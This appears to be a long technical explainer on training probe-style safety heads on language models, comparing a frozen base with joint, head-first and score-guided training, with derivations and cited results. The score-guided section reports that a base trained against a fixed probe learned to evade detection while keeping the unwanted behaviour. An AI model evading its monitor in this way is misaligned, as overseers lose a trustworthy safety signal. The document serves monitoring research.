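# Training a safety head on a language model: freezing the base or training both together

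## What a safety head is, and what can be trained along with it

A safety head, often called a probe in the literature, is a small classifier attached to a language model. As the model processes text, the head uses numbers the model computes internally to produce a score for something an overseer wants to know, such as whether a request is part of a cyberattack or whether a name in an answer is invented. Developers usually train only the head and leave the language model unchanged. They can also train both together so that the model's internal numbers become easier to classify, which tends to improve detection. But those numbers also determine what the model writes, so training both can change its text. The score may also no longer measure what it did before, because the model has been trained to produce it.

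The base model, or base, is the language model that writes the text and whose internals the head reads. The base is frozen if its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while the head trains.

### From text to score

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how this works in a transformer, the standard design: each layer reads the running vector and adds its own result back in. Attention brings over information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the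 step for one token at layer l as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where aₗ is the contribution of attention and fₗ that of the feed-forward network. The vector hₗ is the token's hidden state at that layer. Every token has one at every layer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so a 100-token answer leaves behind 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers.

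To generate text, the base model multiplies the last layer's hidden state for the latest token by an output matrix. The softmax function then turns the result into a probability for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

A linear head does a much smaller calculation on a hidden state. It multiplies the state by a weight vector w of the same length, sums the products, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

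p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. With w = (2, −1), h = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the raw score z is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the head has 4,097 numbers.

Designers choose which layer the head reads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's heads for detecting cyber misuse, which read a layer in the middle of the model. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that detect invented names, dates and citations, which read a layer at about 95% of the model's depth. A head that judges a whole request also needs a rule for combining token scores. Averaging is the simplest, but it can hide a short harmful passage in a long document. If one token scores 5 and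 99 others score −1, the average is −0.94, while the maximum is still 5. Kramár and colleagues built heads around the maximum partly for this reason.

A head does not have to be linear. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) train heads that combine information from every token at every layer of a frozen 3-billion-parameter base. These heads have from about 3,000 to 35 million trained parameters, while most of the separate guard models in the paper's comparison have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

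### Why read the inside of the model

An overseer could instead ask a second language model to judge the text. That often works better, but Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor of comparable capability could double the cost of serving the model. The base already computes its hidden states to answer, so a head adds only its own arithmetic. For a linear head on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, that is 8,192 multiplications per token, against roughly 70 billion for the base. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes use about six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors. A head can also score each token as the base processes it. Obeso and colleagues can flag an invented citation while the base is still writing the answer, and Meyoyan and Del Corro's set-up can halt on an unsafe prompt before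 the user sees any output. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adds that small heads take little compute to retrain and are easy to layer on a base that keeps changing. Safety monitoring is now a common production use for them, according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026).

### What training lowers, and how to grade the result

Training adjusts weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures error. The detection loss is binary cross-entropy. Someone, often another language model, labels each example y = 1 if it has the property and y = 0 if it does not, and the loss is

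BCE(y, p) = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

A head that gives 0.82 to an invented citation incurs a loss of 0.20. The same 0.82 on a genuine citation costs about 1.7.

The base was originally trained on the language-modelling loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the base gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39.

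KL divergence measures how far one set of next-token probabilities lies from another. With q₀ for the original base and q for the trained one, and a sum over every token v in the vocabulary, it is

KL(q₀ ‖ q) = Σ q₀(v) · ln(q₀(v) / q(v))

The KL divergence between the original model and the trained base is zero when both give every token the same probability. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the trained base gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.082. A developer can add it to the training loss as a KL penalty, so that the loss rises as the base drifts from the original. Language-modelling loss can also restrain the base, but more loosely, because it trains the base to predict the text in a dataset without preserving the probabilities the original gave to other tokens.

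KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments, and swapping them in this example gives 0.087. Obeso and colleagues put the trained model first, while *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a paper on training a base to lower a head's score, puts the original model first. The two papers' values therefore aren't directly comparable.

Training every weight of a large base is expensive, so developers often train an adapter in its place. The usual kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a layer's weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices to the layer's output:

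y = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 pair A and B has 131,072, less than 1% as many. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA reduced the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the standard recipe as starting B at zero, so the adapted base initially matches the original exactly. After training, a developer can merge BA into W₀ permanently or keep it separate and switch it off when needed.

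AUROC (or AUC), one of two detection measures that recur in the literature, is the chance that the head scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. For example, a head that detects invented citations might score two invented ones 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine ones 0.6 and 0.1. It ranks three of the four invented-genuine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

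AUROC can make a monitor look better than it would be in practice, because most of the ranking it measures happens at thresholds nobody would use. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to how monitors are used. The developer raises the threshold until only, say, 1% of harmless examples trigger the alarm, then measures the share of harmful examples that still do. If 10 of 1,000 harmless requests and 43 of 100 harmful ones trigger the alarm, recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 43%.

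The 43% comes from McKenzie and colleagues' best head on high-stakes conversations, where their best language-model monitor reached 55%. The linear head that Obeso and colleagues fitted to a frozen Llama-3.3-70B has a respectable AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, but it detects only about 65% of invented entities at a 10% false-positive rate. Shortfalls of this size are the main reason to consider training the base along with the head.

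### The training options

The options below range from freezing the base to training solely to change it. They differ in which weights the head's training signal updates, and in whether the base uses those weights when it generates text.

1. Frozen base with a trained head. Only the head's own weights move, which for a linear head means w and b. The text cannot change, since the output matrix receives exactly the hidden states it received before. An overseer may act on the score and stop an answer, but that decision happens outside the base.

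2. Frozen base with extra weights that only the head uses. The extra weights could be an adapter that is on while the head reads and off while the base writes. The head and the extra weights move, and the text still cannot change. The price is computation: the adapted layers have to process the text a second time. At the extreme, the extra weights amount to a whole second model. McKenzie and colleagues built some of their comparison monitors by removing the output matrix from smaller Llama and Gemma models, attaching a linear head and training everything, while the 70-billion-parameter model under watch stayed as it was.

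3. A shared adapter trained with the head. The head and the adapter move together, and the original weights stay put. Obeso and colleagues insert LoRA adapters into all the layers that come before the head. The adapter is also active during writing, so the text can change; even the layers above the head, which have no adapter, now receive altered hidden states. Switching the adapter off brings back the original writer, but the co-trained head then gets hidden states it was never fitted to.

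4. Full joint training. Every weight in the base and the head can move, and the text can change. With no adapter to remove, a developer who wants the original back needs to have saved a frozen copy.

5. Score-guided training. The base's weights, often in the form of an adapter again, move so that the head gives the base's own text a lower score. A change in the text is the point of the exercise. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* backpropagates through the score directly, and cites earlier projects that used it as a reward or as a way to label which of two answers is preferable.

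A KL penalty can keep the model's text close to the original under a shared adapter or full joint training. But the penalty competes with the detection loss, and it doesn't guarantee unchanged text as a frozen base does.

### Lowering the error and lowering the score

Joint training and score-guided training have different criteria for success, but they are easy to confuse. Both send a gradient, the signal that determines which way each weight moves, from the head back into the base, and both often use LoRA adapters with a KL penalty.

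Write θ for the trainable weights in the base and h(θ) for the hidden state they produce. Joint training, in a simplified form of the loss that Obeso and colleagues use, is

minimise over θ, w and b: (1 − λ) · BCE(y, σ(w·h(θ) + b)) + λ · R(θ)

where the detection loss runs over labelled tokens, R is the restraint (language-modelling loss or KL divergence), and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the restraint counts. The base and the head descend the same loss. With a frozen base θ drops out, λ is zero, and only w and b remain to train.

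For one linear head at one layer, the score-guided objective in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* is

minimise over θ only: max(0, 1 + w·h(θ) + b) + β · KL(q₀ ‖ q)

where β is the weight on the KL penalty. There is no label y in this formula. The first term runs over tokens that the current base itself generates, and it reaches zero once the raw score falls to −1 or below. The KL term runs over ordinary, benign exchanges.

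Suppose a token inside an invented citation has a raw score of 1.5. In joint training, its label is 1 and its detection loss is 0.20. Raising the raw score to 3 would cut that loss to 0.05, so training shifts the base toward hidden states that make the invention easier to detect. In score-guided training, the same token adds 2.5 to the loss, and the base can reduce that only by lowering the score. It may do so by no longer inventing citations, or by still inventing them with hidden states that the head fails to detect. The first term of the formula rewards both equally. On a genuine citation, both objectives push the score down, so they conflict only on the examples the monitor is meant to catch.

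Refitting the head makes the distinction between freezing and joint training even less clear. In one version of the score-guided method, the head is trained for further steps on labelled examples after every update to the base. Both sets of weights change, as in joint training, but the head is trained to reduce its detection error while the base is trained to lower the head's score. The method depended on refitting in that paper's experiments, because a base trained against a fixed head soon learned to evade detection while keeping the unwanted behaviour.

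## What the head's gradient does to a base that can move

The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each number the loss depends on. Training multiplies each slope by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the matching weight. Once the base can move, training also computes the slopes of the detection loss with respect to the hidden state and, through it, every weight that helped produce that state. For a linear head these slopes have a simple form, which explains much of what joint training does to a base.

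### The gradient at the hidden state

For a linear head with raw score z = w·h + b and output p = σ(z), the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two leaves p − y. Since z changes with h at the rate w,

∂BCE/∂h = (p − y) · w

The factor p − y is the prediction error, a number between −1 and 1. The gradient's direction comes entirely from w. So the loss pushes every positive example along w and every negative example the opposite way, and it pushes hardest on the examples the head gets most wrong.

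The earlier example had w = (2, −1), h = (1.5, 0.5), a raw score of 1.5 and p = 0.82. If the token belongs to an invented citation, the error is −0.18. A step with a learning rate of 1 moves the state by (0.36, −0.18), and the raw score rises to 2.41. If the citation is genuine, the error is 0.82, the state moves by (−1.64, 0.82), and the raw score falls to −2.59.

The gradient for the head's weights w is (p − y) · h, so training moves w and the hidden state h at the same time, each along the other. A new head usually starts with random weights, so until it has learned something, it pushes the base's hidden states along a direction unrelated to invented citations.

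### From the hidden state to the weights

Training can't adjust a hidden state directly. It has to change weights, and the same weights process every other input too. The simplest case is a base with one linear layer, h = Bx. The gradient for B is (p − y) · w xᵀ, and after one step with learning rate η, the hidden state of some other input x′ has shifted by

Δh(x′) = −η · (p − y) · (x·x′) · w

The product x·x′ measures how much the two inputs overlap. When training moves the representation of one example, the representations of similar inputs move with it, but those of inputs at right angles to it do not. The change to the head, however, applies to every input.

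In a deep network, a matrix called the neural tangent kernel takes the place of x·x′. It measures how much a weight change made for one example also moves the features of another. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) write the first-order shift in an input's features as a sum over the training examples, where each term is the product of this matrix, the head's weights and the prediction error. In a transformer, the head's gradient on the hidden state lies exactly along w, but the matrix can turn the resulting movement away from w.

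Each layer below the head adds its output to a running vector, so (p − y) · w passes directly back to all of them, along with terms for each layer's effect on the layers between it and the head. Attention also carries the gradient to earlier tokens, so a label on one invented citation can change how the base processes the sentence before it. Layers above the head get no gradient from the detection loss.

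### What reaches the text

A shift at the head's layer carries through the later layers' additions to the output, unless one of them cancels it.

Suppose the head reads the last layer and, for simplicity, that there is no normalisation step before the output matrix, though there usually is one. Let uᵥ be the row of the output matrix for token v. Moving the hidden state by α·w changes that token's score, before the softmax, by α(uᵥ·w). Tokens whose rows point along w become more likely. The probabilities stay the same only if w has the same product with every row, which is unlikely in a matrix with 128,000 rows.

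With just two tokens, A with row (1, 0) and B with row (0, 1), the state (1.5, 0.5) gives A a probability of 0.73. The step that made the invented citation easier to detect raises that probability to 0.82, even though no label concerned A or B.

The language-modelling loss has a different kind of gradient at the same hidden state. It is the sum of q(v)·uᵥ over the vocabulary minus the row of the token that came next, so its direction changes from one token to the next. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that part of this signal is lost on the way back, because it starts with one number per vocabulary token and has to pass into a hidden state with far fewer. The detection error starts as a single number, so it has no such bottleneck.

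### A worked example with two weights

Suppose the base computes one feature from two inputs, h = b1·x1 + b2·x2, where b1 and b2 are weights in the base. The head multiplies h by w and adds no constant. The right answer is x1 + x2, and pretraining has already found the correct feature, b = (1, 1). The only training input is (1, 0), with target 1, and the loss is the squared error (w·h − 1)². The test input is (0, 1), where the right answer is also 1.

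If only the head trains, the loss reaches zero at w = 1. The answer on (0, 1) is then 1·1 = 1, which is correct.

Now train both by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

db1/dt = −2(w·b1 − 1) · w

db2/dt = 0

dw/dt = −2(w·b1 − 1) · b1

The weight b2 never changes, because x2 is zero in the training data. Multiplying the first equation by 2·b1 and the third by 2·w makes their right-hand sides equal. So b1² and w² change at the same rate, and b1² − w² keeps its starting value. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves a general form of this law, in which gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared norms of the weights entering and leaving each neuron.

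Starting from w = 0, the conserved value b1² − w² is 1. Training ends when w·b1 = 1, and substituting w = 1/b1 gives b1² − 1/b1² = 1, so b1 = 1.272 and w = 0.786. The answer on the training input is then exactly right, but the answer on (0, 1) is w·b2 = 0.786. Training increased b1 as well as w, so w only had to reach 0.786, while b2 stayed at 1 because the training input didn't involve it.

If the head starts at w = 2, the conserved value is −3. Training then shrinks the base's feature because the head is too large, and the answer on the unseen input is 1.817.

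| Training | b1 | b2 | w | Answer on (1, 0) | Answer on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, from w = 0 | 1.272 | 1 | 0.786 | 1 | 0.786 |
| Both, from w = 2 | 0.550 | 1 | 1.817 | 1 | 1.817 |
| Head first, then both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four runs fit the training data exactly, so we can't distinguish them by training loss. Stopping early doesn't help either, because the unseen answer equals w, which climbs from 0 to 0.786 in one run and falls from 2 to 1.817 in the other, without reaching 1.

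Head-first training works here because fitting the head brings the error, w·b1 − 1, to zero before the base is unfrozen. All three slopes are then zero, so b stays at (1, 1).

### What the example leaves out

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) points out that the conservation law holds for gradient flow but not for gradient descent, which takes finite steps, as real training does. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) adds that these steps break the law in a consistent direction, toward flatter regions of the loss. The effect on the example is small, since with a learning rate of 0.1, the run from w = 0 ends at an unseen answer of about 0.80 instead of 0.786.

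Under cross-entropy, the head's predicted probability never quite reaches 0 or 1, so its difference from the label is never zero and an unfrozen base always moves a little. The base moves much further if the fitted head still makes mistakes. Obeso and colleagues' linear head on a frozen base missed about a third of invented entities, and each miss would send a large gradient into the base once it was unfrozen. Fitting a head like that one first would reduce the gradient on the base but not remove it.

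The example also assumes that pretraining found the right feature. If it didn't, freezing the base limits how well the head can perform. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that in nonlinear networks, training only the last layer avoids distorting features but prevents the network from learning a task that needs new ones.

The example also contains no text. It shows how the head's answers go wrong on unfamiliar inputs, which is a separate problem from output drift. A jointly trained base could detect invented citations perfectly on every input and still write differently than it did before training.

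### From two weights to real networks

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, prove a general version of the result. Their base and head are both linear, the loss is squared error, and training follows gradient flow. They assume that the pretrained features lie within a distance ε of the correct ones, that the training inputs cover only some of the possible directions, and that the test inputs extend beyond those directions. Then at every moment of joint training,

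√L ≥ √s · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖a‖) / (1 + ‖a‖)² − ε ]

L is the mean squared error on the unfamiliar test inputs, and s measures how much those inputs vary in the direction they cover least. k is the number of features, and a is the correct overall map from input to answer. θ is the angle between the directions the features use and the directions missing from the training data. φ measures how poor the starting head v₀ is compared with the correct head v*, where φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|.

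If the features are perfect, ε is zero, and the bound guarantees some error throughout training for any badly aligned starting head. A correct starting head makes φ zero, so the bound no longer guarantees any error. The bound also guarantees nothing when the pretrained features are poor, because a large ε makes the right-hand side negative, and joint training may well be the better choice in that case. Kumar and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that if the features have some error, training everything gives a lower error than a frozen base on inputs like the training data.

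They tested the theory on image classifiers. In one dataset, the networks trained on sketches and then classified photographs, clip art and paintings. The accuracies below are averages over six training distributions and ten shifted test sets.

| Method | Inputs like the training data | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Head only, frozen base | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head and base together, random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
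| Head first, then both | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training the base together with a randomly initialized head scored 2 points higher than freezing the base on familiar inputs, but 7 points lower on shifted ones. Joint training still trailed the frozen base, by 61.3% to 67.1%, when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to decide when to stop training. Joint training did not do worse on two of the ten shifted sets, but those two were built to resemble the original data closely, which fits the theory. A run with a weaker pretrained network also fits the theory. In that run, joint training scored 71% on shifted images and the frozen base scored 66%.

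Their measurements of how far the features moved fit the theory less closely. In the two-weight example, the unseen input's feature doesn't move at all. On one animal-recognition dataset, joint training moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167, almost 90% as far. On satellite images, the features of shifted inputs moved further than those of familiar ones. The theory correctly predicts which features move more in most cases, but in real networks the features of shifted inputs also move.

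Head-first training cut both movements on the animal dataset to about 0.001. Some of that reduction may come from a smaller learning rate, which Tomihari and Sato note is typical of head-first runs. Head-first training also doesn't always beat freezing the base. With two networks pretrained on image-text pairs, the frozen base scored about 1.5 points higher on shifted images from the same dataset. Kumar and colleagues could prove that head-first training works only for the case where the pretrained features are perfect, and a frozen base would have done just as well in that case.

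### Head-first training on language models

Tomihari and Sato repeated the comparison on 13 text-classification datasets with RoBERTa-base, a small language model that processes text but isn't built to generate it. Head-first training again moved the features less. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it reduced the average movement from 10.6 to 4.6 when used with LoRA adapters.

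Tomihari and Sato found a second reason for this besides the smaller starting error. Under cross-entropy, the norm (length) of a head trained on its own keeps growing. On RTE it went from 0.78 to 31, while ordinary joint training left it at 0.78. Moving the hidden state a distance d along the head's weight vector w changes the raw score by d·‖w‖, so a head that is 40 times longer gets the same change from a movement one-fortieth the size. When they artificially lengthened the head before unfreezing the base, the features moved less in almost every case.

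The two-weight example, where starting from w = 2 did more damage than starting from 0, gave a different result because it used a different loss. Squared error rises when a score overshoots its target, while cross-entropy keeps falling as a score with the right sign gets larger.

A head with larger weights makes the scores overconfident, which is a drawback for monitoring. On RTE, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency was 11.9 percentage points for ordinary LoRA training and 18.1 for the head-first version. Dividing the raw scores by a constant fitted on held-out data reduced the head-first gap to 5.7 points. This correction doesn't change the ranking of examples or the AUROC, but it matters to an overseer who reads a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance.

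None of this measures the effect on generated text. The nearest evidence is in *Medusa* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024), which adds heads that guess several upcoming tokens at once so that the model can write faster. The heads read the hidden states of a chat model, Vicuna-7B, and can be trained together with it or while it stays frozen, though they aren't safety heads. GPT-4 graded the model's answers out of 10.

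| Training | Answer quality | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.17 | none |
| Heads only, frozen base | 6.23 | 2.18× |
| Heads and base together, directly | 5.93 | not reported |
| Heads first, then both | 6.18 | 2.83× |

The frozen base has the same weights as the original, so the 0.06 difference between their grades roughly indicates the noise in the grades. The drop from direct joint training is four times as large. The recipe in the last row also kept the language-modelling loss and used separate learning rates for the heads and the base, so we can't attribute the recovery to the head start alone.

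### When the two losses conflict

Whether the head's push harms the text depends on how it lines up with what the language-modelling loss requires. Write g_d for the gradient of the detection loss with respect to the shared weights and g_t for the gradient of the language-modelling loss. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos = (g_d · g_t) / (‖g_d‖ · ‖g_t‖)

A small step along −g_d changes the language-modelling loss in proportion to −g_d·g_t. The step lowers both losses if the cosine between the two gradients is positive, but improves detection and worsens prediction if it is negative.

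In the two-token vocabulary, the next token determines whether the detection and language-modelling gradients agree or conflict. The calculation uses gradients at the hidden state as a stand-in for the gradients over all the shared weights. For the invented citation, the detection gradient is (−0.36, 0.18). If the next token is A, the language-modelling gradient is (−0.27, 0.27) and the cosine between the two is 0.95, so the head's update also helps language modelling. If the next token is B, the language-modelling gradient is (0.73, −0.73) and the cosine is −0.95, so the same update harms language modelling.

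*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) proposes a rule that uses the extra loss when the cosine between its gradient and the main loss's gradient is zero or positive, and ignores it otherwise. The paper's example has a single weight θ, a main loss (θ − 10)² and an extra loss θ². At θ = −20 both slopes are negative, so the extra loss helps. At θ = 5 the slopes have opposite signs, and following the extra loss would move θ away from 10. In the two-token case, with language modelling as the main loss, training under this rule would use the head's gradient when A comes next and skip it when B does.

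*ForkMerge* (2023) found that conflict between gradients isn't necessarily harmful. A conflicting gradient slows progress on the main task's training data, but it can also reduce overfitting, much as a penalty on large weights does. However, the paper measures harm by how well the model performs the main task on new data. A developer who wants the base to keep producing the same text gains little from a conflict that improves a benchmark score.

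A cosine of zero doesn't guarantee that the model's text stays the same either. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) takes zero to mean that the extra labels have no effect on the main task, but this is true only of the main loss, and only for small steps. The probabilities of tokens other than the actual next one can still change.

A KL penalty applies to every token, but its gradient is zero at first because the adapted base begins identical to the original. The penalty therefore doesn't oppose the head's first update to the base. It starts to counter the head's gradient only after the text has begun to drift.

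### What each training setting controls

The loss weight λ scales the two gradients relative to each other. When language-modelling loss is the restraint, the base follows (1 − λ)·g_d + λ·g_t. In the two-token case where B comes next, the combined step lowers the language-modelling loss if λ is above about 0.27 and raises it if λ is below that. Changing λ doesn't remove the conflict between the gradients, and a value that keeps language-modelling loss from rising on average can still let it rise on particular tokens.

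Separate learning rates control how much the head and the base each adapt. In the two-weight example, if the head learns r times as fast as the base, training conserves r·b1² − w² instead. With r = 10 and w starting at 0, the unseen answer improves from 0.786 to 0.957. Head-first training is the limit as r becomes very large. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head at ten times the base's learning rate on their animal dataset, accuracy on shifted images rose from 77.7% to 80.4%, compared with 82.6% for head-first training.

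The weights' starting sizes have a similar effect, because b1 moves in proportion to w, and w in proportion to b1. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyse a related linear model in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* and find that smaller starting weights in the earlier layers let a network both keep and refine its pretrained features.

A stop-gradient operator, written sg[·], passes a value forward unchanged but passes no gradient back, so a head that reads sg[h] trains normally while its loss has no effect on the base. The base learns only from whatever other loss it has, and if it has none, this is the same as freezing it.

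*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) shows why someone might want that arrangement. Its robot models combine a pretrained model that reads images and text with a new module that outputs arm movements. When the untrained module's gradient reached the pretrained model, the robot followed instructions less well. Told to put a spoon in a bin, for example, it picked up a piece of trash. Freezing the pretrained model gave a success rate of 0%, since its features had never included robot control. The researchers succeeded by stopping the module's gradient and training the pretrained model separately to predict movements as tokens.

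Blocking the head's gradient from reaching the base also prevents any gains the head could have made by changing the base. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) measures these gains in a 135-million-parameter model trained from scratch with an extra head for copying earlier text. The head improved next-token loss by 0.031 when its gradient reached the base and by 0.008 when it didn't, so about three quarters of the benefit came from changing the base. A safety head on a fully pretrained base starts with much better features, so changing the base could account for a smaller share of its benefit.

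The detection loss can reach only the base layers below the head. A head in the middle of a 32-layer base can train the 16 layers below it. One at 95% of the depth, as in Obeso and colleagues' design, can train nearly all of them, and leaves only a layer or two between the altered state and the output. A developer can train fewer layers by placing a stop-gradient below the head. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this kind of limit throughout the network, dividing it into blocks so that each intermediate head trains only the block directly beneath it. A safety head could likewise train a few layers and leave the rest fixed, although the model's text would still depend on the layers that changed.

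## Train the head on a frozen base

The surest way to keep the head's gradient out of the base is to run the base once, save its hidden states and train the head on the saved copies. Google DeepMind trained its cyber-misuse heads this way, as did Anthropic with its heads against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

### The procedure

The procedure starts with labelled text. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, because a head trained with only easy harmless examples may flag anything resembling an attack. People defending computer systems ask much the same questions as people attacking them, so Kramár and colleagues include difficult harmless prompts in their training data, both as single messages and as longer conversations. Similar examples must also stay together when the data is split into training and test sets, or the head can score well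 by recognising a template. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, removed exact duplicates and kept all prompts from one template together.

The developer then runs the base over the text and saves its hidden states. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the states from all layers for 10,000 answers of 100 tokens each take up about 262 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Saving a single layer reduces that to 8.2 gigabytes, and saving one averaged vector per answer reduces it to 82 megabytes. The saved states stay valid throughout training because the base doesn't change, so trying another head takes very little compute. Kramár and colleagues make 1,000 training passes over their saved states, and Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations per dataset.

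The developer chooses the layer, pooling rule and training settings by comparing heads on validation data that none of them trained on. Kramár and colleagues choose the random starting weights the same way. They train the same design from many starting points and keep the head that does best on validation data. That head also tends to do better on the test data.

The last step is to set the threshold using the harmless validation examples. If the allowed false-positive rate is 0.1% and there are 1,000 examples, only one may score above the threshold, so the second-highest score determines where it goes. With 100,000 examples, 100 may score above it, and one odd prompt hardly affects the threshold. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with the largest weight on false alarms.

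Either way, the threshold achieves its target rate only on traffic like the validation data. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated two of Anthropic's language-model classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public set of user conversations. The systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

### What freezing guarantees

Training a head on a frozen base can't change the text the model generates, so the developer can remove the head, replace it or run several at once without retesting the model's text or capabilities.

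But the hidden states may not contain the safety signal at all, even if the head's AUROC is high. In an exploratory blog post, Maruyama and Pace scored prompts along the line from the average harmless hidden state to the average harmful one, at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B. AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing, because particular words gave the harmful prompts away. After a language model reworded the test prompts, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The post is informal, but the control is easy to copy. A head that works equally well on an untrained model is probably detecting vocabulary.

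The signal may also be present in a form a linear head can't detect, or the head may fail on new kinds of input. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes linear heads that predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem will be correct. With the base unchanged, their AUROC was 0.78 on problems like those in training and 0.63 on a set of grade-school problems.

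### Heads that combine tokens and layers

Meyoyan and Del Corro's heads work in two stages. They first combine all the tokens at each layer into one summary vector, then combine the layer summaries into a single vector for a linear classifier. The simplest version takes an average or a maximum at each stage. The second version, a scoring gate, learns which tokens and layers to weight more heavily:

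sᵢ = tanh(w·hᵢ), αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), v = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

The largest version uses multi-head attention, which combines information across tokens before the head pools them. It first shrinks each hidden state to 1/16 or 1/32 of its length to limit the head's size.

The table gives F1 scores in percent on a frozen 3-billion-parameter Llama. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall. ToxicChat consists of real user prompts, and WildGuardMix mixes direct harmful requests with jailbreaks.

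| Classifier | Trained parameters | ToxicChat, trained on ToxicChat | ToxicChat, trained on WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix, trained on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 | 82.8 |
| Scoring gate | 100,000 | 80.5 | 64.8 | 86.0 |
| Multi-head attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 | 88.6 |
| Best separate model | 780 million to 7 billion | 82.2 | 70.8 | 88.9 |

The attention head beats the best separate model in two columns and comes within half a point in the third. Training it on a different dataset lowers its score by 11.6 points, slightly more than the gain from using attention instead of pooling. A better head recovers more of the information in the base, but its training data still needs to resemble the traffic.

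### Polynomial heads

A linear head adds up separate pieces of evidence, so it can miss a property that depends on their combination. For example, if the harmful states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the harmless ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line separates the two groups. Multiplying the two numbers in each state does separate them, because the product is 1 for the harmful states and −1 for the harmless ones.

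Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add products of this kind to a linear head:

s = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ · (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

Here z is the average hidden state over the prompt, k runs from 2 to the chosen degree, and r runs over a fixed number of directions u, each with its own weight λ. In the example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), with k = 2 and weights of 1/4 and −1/4, give exactly the product. A separate weight for every pair of numbers in a 4,096-number state would require 16.8 million weights, while each direction needs 4,097.

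Oldfield and colleagues train the head one degree at a time. They fit the linear part, freeze it, fit the squared terms on top, freeze those, and continue to higher degrees, so the head still works if it stops early. In use, it can stop once its probability is close enough to 0 or 1. Suppose it stops at any probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. A prompt with a linear score of 3 has a probability of 0.95, so the head stops there. A prompt with a linear score of 0.4 has a probability of 0.60, so the head adds the squared terms. If those contribute 2.1, the probability rises to 0.92 and the head stops.

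Polynomial heads were up to 10% more accurate than linear ones on particular categories of harm in WildGuardMix, tested with four bases of up to 30 billion parameters. They beat small neural networks of the same size by up to 6%, but the two were often close. Stopping the polynomial's evaluation early matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear head.

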